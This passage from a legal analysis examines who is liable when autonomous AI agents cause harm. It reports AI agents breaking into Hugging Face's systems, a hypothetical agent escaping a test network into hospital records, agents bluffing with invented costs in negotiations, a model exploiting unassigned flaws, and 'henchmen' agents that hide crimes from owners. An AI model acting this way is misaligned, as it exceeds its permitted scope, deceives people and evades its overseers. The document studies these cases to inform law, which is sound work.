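4. So under those laws, nobody is liable.

Hacking is the clearest example. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, so the law may not cover a break-in by an AI that no human intended. Ayres and Balkin would solve this by changing the laws that require an intention. Another solution is to count the AI agent's aims as the required intention.

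Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, take that second route for some purposes. They criticise what they call "metaphysical denial", the view that AI has no mind and therefore no intentions that matter to the law. In their view, legal intent never described what went on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a paper selling his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court held him to the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken it seriously.

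Gervais and Nay separate three kinds of question. Status questions concern whether an AI system is a legal person with rights. Attribution questions concern whether its conduct counts as somebody's intentional act under a particular law. Governance questions concern how to compensate victims and manage risks, for example through insurance or regulation. Saying an AI system isn't a person answers only the status question. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" as the company's own expression. The court attributed the algorithm's selection to TikTok without needing to decide whether an algorithm could be a person.

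To decide when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional, Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

- autonomy, or how far the system went beyond what people had told it to do
- persistence, or whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- reliance, or whether its design leads people to trust it
- opacity, or whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted
- context, or whether it works in a risky field or with vulnerable people.

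The agents that attacked Hugging Face score very high on autonomy and persistence, while the delivery robot, which repeats one shortcut, scores low on both. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) find the factors useful for organising a case but note that they are not a recognised legal test.

Only autonomy and persistence resemble the evidence from which a court would infer a person's intention. Whether a chatbot invites trust and whether its users are children are relevant to how carefully its developer acted. Opacity may be a good reason to make the developer explain itself, but it isn't evidence of purpose. A court can consider all of these factors in deciding whether the developer was negligent, and treating them as intention carries risks. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so if a victim persuaded a court to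 attribute an intention to a small developer, the insurer might refuse to pay.

Gervais and Nay also anticipate the objection that attribution amounts to personhood. They answer that a court can attribute conduct for one purpose and not for another, that the person behind the system remains responsible, and that the system gains no right to own property or sue. This seems right, so the danger of a second Tin Council doesn't count against their proposal.

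Surprisingly, they reject attributing intent to the AI system itself in criminal law, where denying AI intentions does the most damage. They call this way of closing the gap "tempting", but argue that punishment requires someone who can be blamed. They would instead prosecute people who recklessly release dangerous systems, and they suggest new offences of endangering others in this way. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would therefore change what the law requires.

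### Legal duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue for giving AI agents legal duties without rights, making them what they call "legal actors". Their main reason is that an agent can read a law, work out whether an action would break it, and hold back. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they say, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

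O'Keefe and colleagues expect the objection that many laws require a mental state and that AI systems have none. One answer, close to Bratman's account, is that software can have intentions without feeling anything. Courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence, and with an agent they could examine its instructions, its training, its written reasoning and perhaps its internal workings. The other answer is to drop the mental-state requirement. An agent that made a harmful false statement to get someone's property would then commit "deceptive business practice*", with the asterisk distinguishing it from the human crime.

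By that standard, the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems clearly did something unlawful, and no court would have to settle whether they knew or wanted anything. But a machine's legal duty doesn't help a victim unless someone else must answer for breaches. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require people in some settings to ensure that their agents follow the law. They think the case for this requirement is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and they are unsure where else it should apply. The requirement might not cover a company's private test of hacking skills.

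Their best argument for the duty concerns "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever doing so benefits their owners. Such an agent might hide its crimes even from its owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. If legal responsibility depended only on what humans knew, that ignorance would make the agent more attractive to buyers.

### What a system's goals show about its developer

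The aims of an AI system can also be evidence against its developer, even if the law never treats them as intentions. Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a small web server and sabotaged the work with missing software, refused permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to an easier goal and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and costs to get better terms, although nobody had told them to bluff.

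These experiments are weak evidence on their own, because an AI coding tool designed and ran them with little human steering, and because building a server gives an agent few reasons to change its goal. But a company that knows its agents look for ways round obstacles has little reason to be surprised when they get past a security barrier.

Evidence closer to the July attack comes from a paper of 11 May 2026 on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark whose data the agents were looking for when they broke into Hugging Face. The blogger seldo describes the paper in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* Some of its sixteen authors worked at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", which prove that a hack has worked, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned ones. Using the wrong flaw in an exercise is very different from attacking another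 company, but OpenAI's own researchers had helped to document, two months before the attack, that models go outside an assignment when another route works.

To use this evidence, a claimant must be able to argue that the models pursue goals. Someone who insists that an AI system is only a tool can't make that argument, and the tool description sometimes helps companies. According to Gervais and Nay, the defendants in *Garcia* called their chatbot a neutral tool for users' creative expression, which would make the user responsible for its output. An agent's developer is more likely to say that the agent acted by itself. Each description moves responsibility away from the company, so a judge should be suspicious of a company that switches between them.

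Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction, "Operational Agency", that would help courts trace human culpability through an AI system's behaviour. Jurors who hear about a system's goals may well blame the system too, but in most of the experiments on blame, blaming the system did not make people blame the company less.

### One break-in under four rules

The case of the hospital that spent $2 million after an escaped agent broke into its records shows where these arguments change the result. In a variation of that case, a group of agents broke in, the developer had told them to hack only a dummy company, and an engineer had forgotten to check that the test network was sealed.

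In a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that a reasonable developer would have checked the network. It doesn't have to show that the agents intended anything. Saying that they did gives the developer an extra argument, because someone else's deliberate wrong can break the causal link between a careless act and an injury. Courts usually reject that argument when the precaution was supposed to prevent that very wrong, and the network was sealed to contain hacking agents. In California, AB 316 would probably rule the argument out as well.

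Under strict liability, neither the agents' intentions nor the engineer's mistake would matter. It is unclear whether a court would apply strict liability to a test of hacking agents, as courts do to keeping a tiger, but Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make the developer pay.

Vicarious liability depends more on how the agents are described. The developer is liable for the engineer's carelessness under any description. But suppose the engineer had checked the network properly and the agents had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The hospital could then recover through vicarious liability only if the agents themselves had committed a wrong for which the developer is liable. Saying that they intended the break-in isn't enough because, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out, they still aren't legal persons. The hospital would need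 a rule that treats the agents' conduct as the developer's. Under that rule, it would win even though every employee had been careful.

The American hacking statute requires an intentional break-in. Nobody committed that crime, whether or not the agents have intentions, because a company's guilt depends on what its employees did and thought. Congress could let prosecutors attribute the agents' intentions to the company, but the company might then be guilty of deliberate hacking when the worst thing any employee had done was forget a check. An offence of recklessly releasing dangerous agents would be fairer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap of this kind in British law, whose hacking statute dates from 1990.

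| Is the developer liable? | The agents have no intentions | They have intentions, but no rule attributes these to the developer | A rule attributes them to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (the missed check) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability, if it applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vicarious liability for the agents' own conduct | No | No | Yes |
| Hacking offence that requires intent | No | No | Possibly |

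Granting that the agents have intentions changes nothing until a court or legislature adds a rule attributing what the agents do to their developers. Such a rule need not mention intentions. It could make developers liable in civil cases for anything their agents do that would be unlawful if a person did it, and the hospital would then get its $2 million without a debate about whether machines have minds. Denying that the agents are conscious therefore doesn't hurt the hospital's case, but denying that they pursue goals could defeat its negligence claim, because their known habit of working around obstacles is the best evidence that the engineer should have checked.

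### Nobody needs to punish the machine

A few scholars would go further and hold AI systems themselves criminally liable, as Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010. Gervais and Nay reject the idea for much the same reasons that punishing a delivery robot is pointless.

None of the positions compared here depends on blaming the machine. Ayres and Balkin say that AI programs are not the responsible actors, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would refuse them legal personality. Gervais and Nay hold that a system can have enough purpose for attribution and still not be "a candidate for blame". O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to treating an agent as a wrongdoer, but they want its duties enforced mainly through how people build it and penalties on those people. If a future agent turned out to be conscious, that might change how people ought to treat it, but it would not change the fact that the engineer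 left the test network open.
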